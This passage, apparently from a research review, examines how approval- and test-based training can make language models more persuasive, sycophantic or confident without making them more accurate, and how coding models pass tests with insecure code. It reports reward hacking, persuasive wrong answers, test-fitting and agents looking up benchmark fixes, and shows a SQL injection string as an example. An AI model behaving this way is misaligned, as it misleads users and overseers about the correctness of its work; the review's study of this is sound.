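Chandna and colleagues next repeated the reading experiment using the general reward, with several changes. They gave the full passage to both the language model and the reward model. This required a model that could handle longer text, so they replaced Llama 2 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They also had the model write out its reasoning before answering, whereas in the original experiment it answered first and argued for its answer afterward. Reward and accuracy now rose together, accuracy from 49% to 72%.

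Some of these changes went beyond fixing bugs and gave the reward model help that Chatbot Arena's voters did not have. Its new instructions told it to judge whether the answer was correct, and explained that quotations would be marked as verified or unverified against the story. The run is good evidence that a reward model trained on ordinary human votes can improve correctness when it has the relevant text and instructions to check answers. It is weaker evidence about what happens when the reward comes from people who can't check them.

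To find out which changes mattered, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but again shortened the language model's passages and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the improvement depended on the full passage. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. They conclude that the original result is fragile, since either a newer model or more realistic prompts were enough to remove it, though they did not test which of the two was responsible.

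That conclusion is reasonable, but it conflicts with the critique's claim that the missing text entirely explains the reward hacking in the original run. If it did, removing the text again should have brought the hacking back. Chandna and colleagues also counted a run as hacking only if accuracy fell, whereas Wen and colleagues' main finding was that approval rose while correctness stayed about the same. A run in which reward rises and accuracy stays at chance would count as hacking only by the second standard.

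The repetition also had no human raters. Chandna and colleagues argue that a model probably has to exploit its reward model before it can exploit people. This is plausible, but a model can become more accurate overall and also more persuasive when it is wrong. The corrected model was wrong 28% of the time, and only by having people judge those answers could the team have learned whether the errors had become harder to catch. The team did not repeat the experiment with the task-specific reward either. Each corrected run used eight high-end graphics processors for about three days, and the team had a small academic budget.

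### The original team's reply

In a reply included in the forum version of the critique, Wen's team defended the shortened passages and the reward model's missing text. They said that truncation is common in popular reinforcement learning software, including the library they used, and that while leading laboratories may be able to train on long texts, many other companies cannot. This explains how the limit arose, but not why it was so low that nine in ten questions became unanswerable. A developer who noticed that would normally shorten the task or switch models, and Llama 3.1, which accepts 128,000 tokens, had come out a few months before the paper.

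Their defense of omitting the text is stronger. They said real raters do not have time to check a long article for every answer, so a reward model without the article is a realistic substitute for them. For the task-specific reward, the reward model had roughly the same information as the judges it imitated, who could not read the passages either. But those judges could use a tool that verified quotations, and some of them read a debate between two models on opposite sides. A reward model without the tool can't distinguish a genuine quotation from an invented one. A hurried rater who has the passage is also better off than a rater without it, because even three minutes is enough to look up a quotation or two.

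Wen's team also maintained that the misleading behavior was unintended. They had not prompted the model to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. They now described the work as a "model organism", meaning a model built with a known flaw to study its effects. This claim is more modest than the one in the paper, where they had contrasted their work with earlier studies that used rewards designed to be hacked and said their own results came from standard practice.

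### What the dispute leaves standing

Chandna and colleagues neither repeated nor challenged the human measurements, so those results largely stand. After the models were trained against a reward that could not detect errors, their wrong answers persuaded more people, including people who had the passage in front of them. Training could have produced arguments that raised the reward model's score without persuading more people. The dispute is about how often ordinary training creates the same conditions.

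The result on the reading task applies when the model usually cannot know the answer and the reward cannot measure whether its answer is correct. This may happen when users ask about events after the model's training or about documents it has not received. The result is a poor guide to training in which the model has the evidence and could earn approval by being right.

Neither team tested the case that is probably most common, where the model has the full text and the rater or reward model does not. Lang and colleagues' theory covers this case, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) provides some evidence. It trained models to argue about QuALITY passages before an AI judge that could not read the passages. Training a single adviser to be more persuasive did not make the judge more accurate, but it also didn't cause the large loss of accuracy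 that Wen and colleagues found in people. Training two models to debate each other raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points.

The programming result is stronger evidence. About two-thirds of the problem descriptions were complete, and Chandna and colleagues measured the starting model's accuracy at 35%, so it had some skill to build on. The gold-label run improved correctness, which shows that the task was learnable. The remaining weakness is the reward, a rule the researchers wrote to check only two easy tests. The finding applies best to training that relies on similarly shallow checks. A developer with a thorough test suite can avoid this failure, but not faults that tests rarely cover, such as many security flaws.

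Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that training on users' own reactions has already produced misleading behavior in deployed systems. But they doubt that training on paid annotators' judgments has nearly as large an effect as the original figures suggest.

### AI judges that had all the information

No published study appears to have corrected the faults and repeated the experiment with human raters. The closest later work replaces the raters with AI judges. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had models answer school mathematics problems and judge their own answers, then trained them on those judgments with DPO. The judge had the whole problem and needed no outside text. In the main test, with a 4-billion-parameter model, the judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed near 20%. The share of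 wrong answers it approved rose from 65% to 91%.

The same model could solve 93% of these problems when it worked through them itself, so it had the information and ability to catch most of the errors. But when it saw a finished answer, it tended to accept anything plausible. Withholding information from the judge, as Wen and colleagues' code did, is therefore not necessary for this kind of failure. The more persuasive errors also fooled judges that were not used in the training. A larger model from the same family accepted 57% of wrong answers before the training and 77% after it, and a model from a different developer accepted 76% before and 92% after. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's approval did not become inflated and accuracy rose by about 3 points.

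Zhou's main test had a handicap of its own, because the answer format prevented the model from writing out its reasoning. This kept accuracy low on purpose. A short calculation shows why that matters. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy, $f$ the judge's false positive rate and $m$ the share of right answers that the judge rejects. The judge's approval rate is $a(1-m)+(1-a)f$, so it exceeds accuracy by

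$$(1-a)f-am\;\le\;1-a$$

Approval can therefore exceed accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong. The limit is 50 points for a model that guesses between two options and 28 points for one that is right 72% of the time, as in Chandna and colleagues' corrected run. When Zhou allowed written reasoning, accuracy started between 76% and 88%, and the gap between approval and accuracy after training was only 9 to 13 points. This fits the corrected run, in which a model that could find the right answer had less to gain from persuasion.

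Models still have many opportunities to mislead on tasks they often fail. In a programming test with normal reasoning, Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each problem and kept one that the judge approved. The gap between approval and correctness grew from 20 points with a single program to 59 points with this selection, while the share of selected programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

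Results also vary between runs of the same experiment. Zhou repeated the mathematics training five times with a Gemma model, changing only the random seed. Approval rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs, with no clear change in accuracy, but approval did not rise in the other two. A single run could miss the effect by chance, so a corrected version of Wen and colleagues' experiment would need several training runs as well as human raters.

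## Factual accuracy and confidence before and after preference tuning

Wen and colleagues' reading model could rarely find the answer in the shortened passages, so its accuracy had almost no room to fall. Accuracy can fall further on questions about facts that the model learned in pretraining. Several groups have tested models on such questions before and after tuning, and a few also tested them between stages. Supervised fine-tuning usually comes before RLHF or DPO, and either stage could make the finished model less truthful, so the intermediate tests help show which stage was responsible.

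### Losses that begin before preference tuning

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, followed four models through both stages: Llama-7B and three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They used about 100,000 pairs of answers from a general preference dataset published by Anthropic. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred answers, then applied DPO to one copy and PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, to another.

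| Property | Test | Average change | Stage behind most of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Choosing the true answer to 817 questions | Accuracy fell 25% | Supervised |
| Stereotypes | Agreeing with 1,152 biased statements | Agreement rose 150% | Supervised |
| Privacy | Revealing details the user asked it to keep private | Leakage rose 12% | Preference tuning |
| Recognizing wrongdoing | Calling 983 immoral actions immoral | Improved by 31% | Both |

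The changes are relative to the pretrained models' scores. On the wrongdoing test, for example, the models missed 56.8% of the immoral actions before any tuning, 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO. The truthfulness result may be smaller than it sounds, because a drop from 32% to 24% would count as a 25% loss. Each question has four or five options, so guessing alone scores 20% to 25%.

Most of the loss in truthfulness and most of the rise in stereotyping came from the supervised stage, so optimizing for approval doesn't fully explain either change. Votes had some influence on that stage, because the models imitated answers that raters had preferred. But models that imitate a preferred answer also learn its faults, including those that the rejected answer shared or had in a worse form. For example, an automatic detector flagged 5.7% of the preferred answers as highly toxic, against 8.6% of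 the rejected ones. Imitating the preferred answers made the models slightly more toxic, and training on comparisons between preferred and rejected answers then made them less toxic, with no clear change overall. Researchers could separate the effect of the votes from the effect of imitation by fine-tuning another copy on the rejected answers, but this experiment didn't include one.

The gain on wrongdoing and the loss on stereotypes may also come partly from the same change, a greater tendency to answer "yes". The stereotype test counts how often the model agrees with a biased statement. In the wrongdoing test, each question is whether an action is against human morality, and the correct answer is always "yes" because every action on the list is immoral. A model that answered "yes" to everything would get the worst possible score on stereotypes and a perfect one on wrongdoing. Li, Krishna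 and Lakkaraju attribute the stereotype result to sycophancy, which could also have raised the wrongdoing score. Adding harmless actions to the list would have shown how much of the gain came from this tendency.

Privacy is therefore the clearest loss from preference tuning itself. In this test, a user gives the model personal information, stresses that it is private, and then asks for it. The researchers suggest that preference data train models to comply with the latest request. The harm in this test is debatable because the user is asking for information they supplied, but the same behavior would matter in a system that serves several users. The researchers expect similar trends in larger models but did not test any.

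### Longer answers with more false claims

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used a much larger model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, to write biographies of 183 people. An automatic tool split each biography into claims and checked them, and the researchers counted the true and false ones separately. They put five examples in the pretrained model's prompt to get usable biographies from it.

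| Model | True claims per biography | False claims per biography | Average share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% |
| After DPO | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% |
| With FLAME's changes to both stages | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9% |

Each stage added claims to the biographies, but only about 30% of the added claims were true. The model had apparently already included the facts it could reproduce most reliably, so when training pushed it to write more, it mostly made things up. As in the Pythia experiment, the supervised stage did more harm, adding 13.3 of the 21.5 additional false claims.

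The reward for DPO came from the model itself, which graded its own answers on how well they followed instructions. Such grades tend to favor long, detailed answers. After DPO the biographies were about 22% longer, and on a general test of instruction-following an AI judge preferred the new model's answers to the starting model's 72.9% of the time, which would have looked like a large improvement to a developer tracking that figure. No people rated the answers, so the experiment shows the effect of a reward that favors detail, not the effect of human votes. But people often favor detail too, as the Search Arena votes showed, and they would have to look up dozens of claims to notice the drop in accuracy.

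DPO lowered the share of true claims in some cases, but on 241 factual requests from the instruction-following test, the share rose from 38.6% to 41.6%. The number of false claims per answer also rose, from 29.0 to 34.6. Which figure matters more depends on how the answer is used. A student collecting ideas to check may be better off with the longer answers after DPO, but a patient who might act on any one claim probably isn't.

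A pilot study with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 helps explain why training can produce false claims even when the training examples are good. Lin and colleagues gave the pretrained model a search tool, which raised the average share of true claims in its biographies from 39.1% to 55.4%. They then trained a copy to imitate these biographies without the tool. It scored 35.7%, lower than a copy trained on the model's unaided biographies (37.9%). DPO lowered the score much further, to 23.5%, when the search-assisted biographies were the preferred answers and the unaided ones were the rejected answers.

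The training set covered only 500 people, whose biographies contained little information about anyone else, but the model could learn from them to write as if it had looked things up. Unlike the causes of silent regression in earlier sections, this one doesn't require raters to make mistakes. Even raters who always picked the more accurate answer could make a model less accurate if the better answers came from a writer who had information the model lacked.

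For questions that call for facts, FLAME therefore replaces the human-written examples in the supervised stage with the pretrained model's own answers. The DPO stage adds pairs in which a fact-checker with access to search has picked the more accurate of the model's own answers. These changes cut false claims from 35.0 to 28.5 per biography, and the AI judge rated the FLAME and ordinary DPO models about equally, preferring the FLAME model 51.2% of the time. For one little-known subject, Marianne McAndrew, the ordinary DPO model wrote a detailed biography full of errors, while the FLAME model wrote a short one. The FLAME model still made about twice as many false claims per biography as the pretrained model.

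### Why another study found fewer hallucinations after RLHF

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Dawn After the Dark*, reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They applied RLHF to two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Alpaca and Vicuna, and measured the share of answers that contained at least one false statement. On general-knowledge questions, it fell from 65.3% to 55.3% for Alpaca and from 64.5% to 53.8% for Vicuna. It also fell by between 2 and 15 percentage points in biomedicine, finance and education, but changed by only about one point in science.

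The reward explains most of the disagreement. To build the training pairs, the researchers had GPT-4 list the false statements in a model's answer and rewrite it, up to five times, until it found none. The reward model then learned to prefer the corrected answer to the original. This training used the same method as RLHF, but it rewarded accuracy as GPT-4 judged it, not raters' general approval.

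The size of the improvement is less certain. GPT-4 also checked the final answers, so the models may partly have learned to avoid what GPT-4 marks as false. However, its verdicts matched human labels more than 91% of the time in every subject. The answers also became more concise, which may explain part of the gain. In education, the share of Alpaca's answers with any false statement fell by 15 percentage points, but the share of individual statements that were false fell only from 28.9% to 26.3%.

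Starting from the same supervised model, Lin and colleagues applied DPO using only the pairs ranked for accuracy. False claims per biography fell from 26.8 to 23.9, whereas DPO on the ordinary pairs had raised them to 35.0. This is nearly a clean test of two copies of a model trained for different rewards, though the sets of pairs also differed in size. The AI judge preferred the accuracy-trained model's answers to the ordinary DPO model's only 40.8% of the time.

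Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) report a result in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* that is harder to explain by the reward. They tuned LLaMA-7B on preference data covering general instructions and safety. On instructions unlike those in training, DPO and a related method, KTO, scored higher on factuality than supervised fine-tuning alone. The way they measured factuality may explain this. An AI judge decided whether each answer was at least as accurate and complete as a reference answer, so an answer with more true claims could be favored even if it also had more false ones. The judge's factuality verdicts also agreed with human annotators only 77.6% of the time. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that tuning on general preferences always makes a model less factual.

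### Confidence after tuning

A false claim does less harm if the model signals that it is unsure. Researchers can measure a model's confidence by the probability it assigns to its answer. They usually sort answers into ten bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. The result is the expected calibration error, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated model.

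The best-known evidence that tuning damages calibration is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The pretrained model's confidence closely tracked its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but the tuned model's confidence tracked it much less closely. Newer models show the same pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the pretrained and tuned versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. On a standard multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average and calibration error by 13.1 points. Calibration got worse in all six models, but by very different amounts. The error of the largest Llama rose from 0.057 to 0.080, and that of the smallest Gemma from 0.062 to 0.384. Putting the questions in the chat format that users see made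 calibration slightly worse still.

These comparisons treat all tuning as one step. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the stages using Tülu 3, a family of models built on Llama 3.1 8B whose developers published a version from each stage. The researchers asked 22,267 trivia questions and counted an answer as confident if its tokens averaged a probability of at least 95%.

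| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Wrong share of confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 6.5% | 0.3% (63 answers) | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% (258) | 8% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% (621) | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 24.6% | 3.8% (852) | 13% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, is the most informative. Confident errors would become more common in any model that grew more confident, and confident right answers nearly quadrupled here. But the wrong share also tripled, so a confident answer became a weaker sign of a correct one. (The 13% is not in itself proof of overconfidence. Most answers were about three tokens long, and three tokens at 95% each give only an 86% chance for the whole answer.)

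DPO added 363 of the 789 additional confident errors, more than any other stage. Supervised fine-tuning added 195. The final stage added 231 even though it rewarded only answers that a program had verified, so optimizing for approval can't explain the whole increase. Huang and colleagues also report that tuning multiplied confident errors 10 to 35 times across five pairs of models. That figure is harder to trust because their tables are inconsistent about whether tuning raised or lowered the accuracy of some of those models.

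Under the RLHF objective, rewarding correct answers should damage calibration. Suppose a pretrained model is perfectly calibrated on a group of similar questions, giving one answer a probability of 70% and the alternative 30%. Training then gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the likelier answer earns 0.4 more on average. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1, the exact solution multiplies that answer's odds by $e^{0.4/0.1}\approx 55$, which raises its probability to 99%. Accuracy rises from 58% to 70%, because the model now almost always gives its best guess. But the model now assigns 99% to an answer that is right only 70% of the time, because the probability reflects how strongly training favored giving that answer.

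DPO also pushes the model to keep widening the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, because widening it lowers the loss on each pair no matter how large the gap already is. If 40 of 100 raters had chosen the other answer, their votes would limit the gap, but a dataset that records only one winner per pair omits them. Huang and colleagues capped the gap, with a lower cap where the starting model was less certain. After eight passes through the training data, the capped version made 35.3% fewer confident errors than ordinary DPO, compared with only 2.4% fewer after one pass.

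Other experiments also suggest that the training objective affects calibration, whoever supplies the preferences. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained one small model in several ways on the same data and found that supervised training gave well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and DPO made calibration worse. The DPO pairs set correct answers against wrong or empty ones, with no votes involved. Supervised training probably did better here than in Tülu 3 because the examples were mostly short, correct labels. If 70 of 100 similar examples have the same label, a model imitates them best by giving that label a probability of 70%. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found the worst calibration in models tuned with DPO, and improved it with further fine-tuning.

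Users of a chatbot don't see these probabilities, though software that withholds uncertain answers may rely on them. Users see the confidence a model expresses in words, which raters probably do influence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Leng and colleagues (2025), who found that reward models often favor highly confident answers whether or not they are correct. This bias could come from raters like Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers, who missed more errors when the tone was assertive. Benchmarks also favor confident answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most of them give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model always does at least as well by guessing.

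When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models directly how confident they were, the tuned versions were again worse calibrated than the pretrained ones. The models were also 16 to 27 points more confident on average, depending on how the researchers asked, in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. Presenting a model's answer as the user's therefore improved calibration without retraining.

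Confident errors are hard to remove after training. Huang and colleagues tried five methods, including telling the model to express uncertainty and taking a vote across ten of its answers. None removed more than 8.3% of the confident errors, and some also spoiled many correct answers. Voting helps little because the model often makes the same mistake every time.

All of these recent results come from open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so they don't show how well calibrated the largest commercial models of late 2026 are.

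### Training for warmth

Raters may also reward a pleasant manner. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, April 2026) tested how training a model to be friendlier affects its accuracy. The study used supervised fine-tuning, without votes or a reward model, so it is evidence about training for a trait that people like, and only indirectly about training on their approval.

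The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies to be warmer while keeping their meaning and factual content. They then trained GPT-4o and four open models of roughly 8 to 70 billion parameters on the rewritten replies. Human raters confirmed that the trained models came across as warmer.

The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of test questions. Errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on questions about common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, and starting error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. (The paper's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points.) The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief.

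Most standard tests would not have detected the problem. The warm models did about as well as the originals on a broad multiple-choice exam and on school mathematics, and they refused harmful requests about as often. Only the smallest model was an exception, losing 8.6 points on the multiple-choice exam. The training apparently left the other four models' knowledge intact but made their use of it in conversation less reliable.

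Fine-tuning of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the five models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points below the originals' to 3 points above, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. Warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth, but this control rules out the conversations and the training procedure as the main cause of the warm models' higher error rates. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

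The rewritten replies were supposed to be as accurate as the originals, and the researchers checked a sample of 50 against them. If the rest were accurate too, the models did not learn the errors from their examples. One explanation the researchers offer is that people who write warmly also tend to soften unwelcome truths, so a model trained on a great deal of human conversation links the two habits, and training on one strengthens the other. The covariance theorem leaves out this kind of spillover between questions.

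In *Empathy by Design*, accuracy scores rose along with empathy, but the warm training answers were also simple and cautious, and the scoring was weak. Ibrahim and colleagues used questions with established answers and checked their automatic scoring against human annotations, so their result is more reliable, but it doesn't show that warmth always reduces accuracy. They suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, but didn't test this. Instructing three of the original models to be warm, without fine-tuning them, also tended to increase errors, but less than fine-tuning did and less consistently.

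## Code: faults that pass tests and review

Anyone who runs a program can see whether it does what they asked, at least on the inputs they try. It is much harder to see whether the program resists attack, whether other people can maintain it, or what it does with unusual inputs. Training on approval looks safer for code than it is because the visible behavior is so easy to check.

Automated tests have also replaced raters in much of the training of coding models. A test runs the model's program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Its result is the same every time and doesn't depend on how confident the model sounds. But it covers only the inputs and outputs that someone thought to include. The covariance theorem applies to any reward, whether it comes from tests or votes.

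### A flaw that the tests miss

Suppose a shop asks a coding model for a function that looks up a customer's orders in a database, and the model writes this:

```python
def find_orders(db, customer):
    query = f"SELECT id, total FROM orders WHERE customer = '{customer}'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

The function pastes the customer's name into a command in SQL, a language for querying databases. It passes two tests. One checks that searching for Lee, who has one order, returns that order. The other checks that searching for a name that isn't in the database returns an empty list.

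Now someone types `' OR '1'='1` into the search box. The command that reaches the database ends like this:

```sql
WHERE customer = '' OR '1'='1'
```

Since '1' always equals '1', the condition holds for every row, and the function returns every customer's orders. Programmers call this attack SQL injection. The usual remedy is a parameterized query, which sends the name separately from the command so that the database treats it only as data:

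```python
def find_orders(db, customer):
    query = "SELECT id, total FROM orders WHERE customer = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (customer,)).fetchall()
```

Both versions return the same results for Lee and for the missing customer, so a reward based on these two tests does not favor the safe one. A test with the attack string would distinguish them. A test with the name O'Brien would too, because the apostrophe ends the quoted text early and makes the unsafe version crash.

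### Writing code to fit the tests

A model that can see the tests may write code to fit them. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) gave models the tests along with the problem description and found that they treated the tests as the real specification. In one task, they wrote code that handled local files only as file URLs, because the tests implied this. In other cases, they included code from the tests in the program. More programs passed, but the code was often harder to maintain.

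Developers also use tests to choose which programs a model learns from, so gaps in the tests can affect training even without a reward. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) found that filtering the training programs with more demanding tests produced better models. The best filter raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt by 7 percentage points over the starting model.

Tests can also be too strict. Many benchmarks take their tests from real projects, where someone wrote them to validate one particular change. OpenAI points out that such tests can be a poor standard for judging other solutions to the same problem.

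The best models now pass nearly all the tests on some well-known benchmarks. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the leading system had reached 97% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from open-source projects. A score that high leaves little room to show which of the best models writes better code. OpenAI had stopped using the benchmark in February because models were increasingly likely to have seen its contents in training.

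### How often working code is insecure

*SecureForge* (Einstein, Liu et al., 2026) tested recent models on 250 harmless coding requests, ten for each of 25 common types of weakness. A language model wrote tests for each request, which the coding models could see. The researchers then checked the outputs with a static analyzer, a program that looks for dangerous patterns in code without running it. Even when the researchers asked for secure production code and named the weakness to avoid, the analyzer found a flaw in 23% of the outputs. About 13% of the outputs had a flaw and still passed the tests, so the tests rejected fewer than half of the flawed programs.

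The researchers had picked requests that tended to produce flawed code, so these rates are not estimates for ordinary use. The analyzer can also raise false alarms, and it checked each program as a single file, so it would miss flaws that depend on the rest of a system. Still, the result shows that asking for secure code, even in specific terms, is not enough to ensure it.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a stricter check in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* "Vibe coding" means describing a feature to an AI agent and accepting the code with little review. Their benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 tasks, each based on a feature in an open-source project that a human programmer wrote with a vulnerability and someone later fixed. The researchers removed the feature and asked an agent to write it again from a description that didn't mention security. They then used separate tests to check whether the feature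 worked and whether it resisted the original attack.

The agent that solved the most tasks, built on Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote working code for 57% of them, but 79% of those solutions were insecure. It wrote code that was both working and secure for 11.8% of tasks. Telling it exactly which type of weakness to avoid raised that figure only to 15.1%, and slightly fewer of its solutions worked.

One of the agent's failures was in Django, a popular framework for building websites, where it had to write the function that checks a password at login. When an account has no usable password, the project's fixed version runs a fake check so that the response takes about as long as usual. The agent's version returned immediately. It gave the right answer, but an attacker who timed the responses could work out which usernames exist. A test that compares only outputs can't detect this, nor can a user logging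 in.

The 79% isn't a fair comparison with human programmers, because the benchmark includes only features that a human first implemented insecurely. Measured the same way, those first human versions would all count as working but insecure. The agents may also have had help from online searches. In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) had to forbid agents working on SusVibes from searching online for the project's original fix, after finding that they often did so.

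Newer models do better, but the problem remains. Kadam tested thirteen current models and found that those with greater general ability wrote more secure and maintainable code, but not faster code. Frontier agents still wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten SusVibes tasks, compared with 45% for the Claude 4 agent. The newer agents solve more tasks, though, so insecure solutions are probably a smaller share of their working code.

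Wang, Peng and colleagues looked for the reason by comparing how two agents worked on tasks both could solve. The less secure agent, Qwen 3.5 35B, was less than half as likely as GPT 5.6 Sol to plan and test for the relevant security risk. It tended to stop once its code passed the functional tests. One would expect this from a model trained mainly to pass such tests, but a weaker model might also do it because it doesn't recognize the risk.

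### What maintainers and users notice

People who know a codebase well notice some faults that tests miss. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers from three open-source projects in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts. The four maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five AI models without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

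The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68%. METR allowed for this by expressing each model's approval rate as a percentage of the human rate. After this adjustment, approval was still 24 points below the test score on average, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to accept. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or did not fix the problem at all, which the tests were supposed to check.

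The conditions put the models at some disadvantage. Each had a single attempt, while a human contributor would normally revise a patch after feedback. METR also expects that better prompting would solve many of the problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old.

Differences between models suggest that performance on what the tests miss can get better or worse as test scores rise. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more cases in which its passing patches didn't do what they were meant to do. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main improvement was in code quality, which the tests do not measure. METR's data can't show whether that improvement came from greater ability or from training that rewarded quality directly.

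A maintainer's decision resembles a developer's vote more than a test result does, but it doesn't reliably show whether code is secure. METR asked for an ordinary review, in which a maintainer could easily miss the Django flaw.

Ordinary users are probably worse judges. In one experiment Kadam describes, people with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. If people like these voted on a model's programs, a reward model might learn to prefer the unsafe version of the order function, because some users would find it easier to read.

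### Did tuning make the code less secure?

AI models wrote insecure code before preference tuning became common. Kadam cites a study of GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant released in 2021, in which about 40% of 1,689 programs were vulnerable. OpenAI didn't publish its RLHF recipe until 2022. Models learn from human code, which contains many of the same flaws, so they can write insecure programs without preference tuning. Preference tuning could still make the problem better or worse.

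Few models have security scores from both before and after preference tuning. Kadam reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code, and only 70 measured any quality other than the one they were trying to improve. RLHF is known to favor longer answers, which might also make code more verbose, but Kadam notes that the research behind this idea did not examine code quality directly. Some studies publish before-and-after scores for training that rewards security, which is meant to fix the problem.

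The most direct evidence comes from training on tests. In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025), Yao, Wang and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder with reinforcement learning. In one version, the only reward was the share of tests passed. They checked the programs with their own analyzer for the security tasks and a standard type checker for maintainability. The table, calculated from their published pass rates, shows the share of working programs in which these tools found no fault, before and after training.

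| Model size | Database queries (SQL injection) | Other security tasks | Algorithm problems (maintainability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 49% → 3% | 29% → 12% | 25% → 30% |
| 3 billion | 45% → 7% | 39% → 27% | 20% → 20% |
| 7 billion | 91% → 4% | 37% → 37% | 18% → 18% |

The database results are a clear case of silent regression, with tests in place of a rater. After training, the largest model solved 74 of 85 tasks, up from 55, but the number of solutions that both worked and had no detected flaws fell from 50 to 3.

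If safe and unsafe queries always earned the same score, as in the order example, the covariance theorem would predict no change. The collapse suggests that programs with string-built queries passed more tests, perhaps because such queries are easier for a small model to get right. Building queries from strings could also have spread from tasks where it helped to tasks where it made no difference, an effect the theorem doesn't cover.

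The other two columns are much less alarming. On the other security tasks, the largest model's working programs were as safe after training as before. It solved 78% of the tasks, up from 30%, so the share of all tasks with a working, safe solution rose from 11% to 29%. Maintainability hardly changed, though it improved slightly in the smallest model. Training on tests therefore doesn't always damage properties the tests don't check, but the damage can be severe.

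These models are small. Yao and colleagues also designed their analyzer to miss as few flaws as possible, so it may have flagged some harmless queries. The experiment is good evidence that a narrow reward can make code less secure, but it used no votes, so it is only indirect evidence about human approval.

Even training unrelated to code can make the programs a model writes less secure. *SoK* (2025) fine-tuned models on non-code text, such as everyday comments, and found 16% more vulnerabilities in the programs the models then wrote. With hazardous text, the increase was 34%. The programs still worked about as well as before. A drop in a commercial model's security scores would therefore not be enough to show that preference tuning was the cause.

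*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni et al., 2025) found that DPO made small code models less likely to write both the preferred and the rejected programs, and more likely to write programs in neither group. Even if developers always voted for the safer program, the tuned model might therefore write something else.

### Twice the output, with no rise in reversions

If AI-written code were much worse than human code, companies that rely on it should have to undo more of their changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told staff to double their output with AI. Output, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase), rose from a monthly average of 21.2 per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labeled about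 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers also didn't seem to spend the days after an AI-written change repairing it, since bug fixes were no more likely than new features to follow over the next one or two weeks. The researchers interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That is reasonable, because the study covers more than two years of real work, and a serious decline in whether the code worked would probably have shown up.

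But counting reversions would miss most of the faults in this section. Someone has to notice a fault before they can undo the change, and the unsafe order function works for nearly every customer, so it might stay in use for years before an attacker or a security audit exposed it. Even then, the company would probably fix the function rather than remove it, and the flaw would never appear in the count. Each project in SusVibes handled its original vulnerability this way. Code that is hard to maintain is even less likely to cause a reversion, because it only makes later changes slower.

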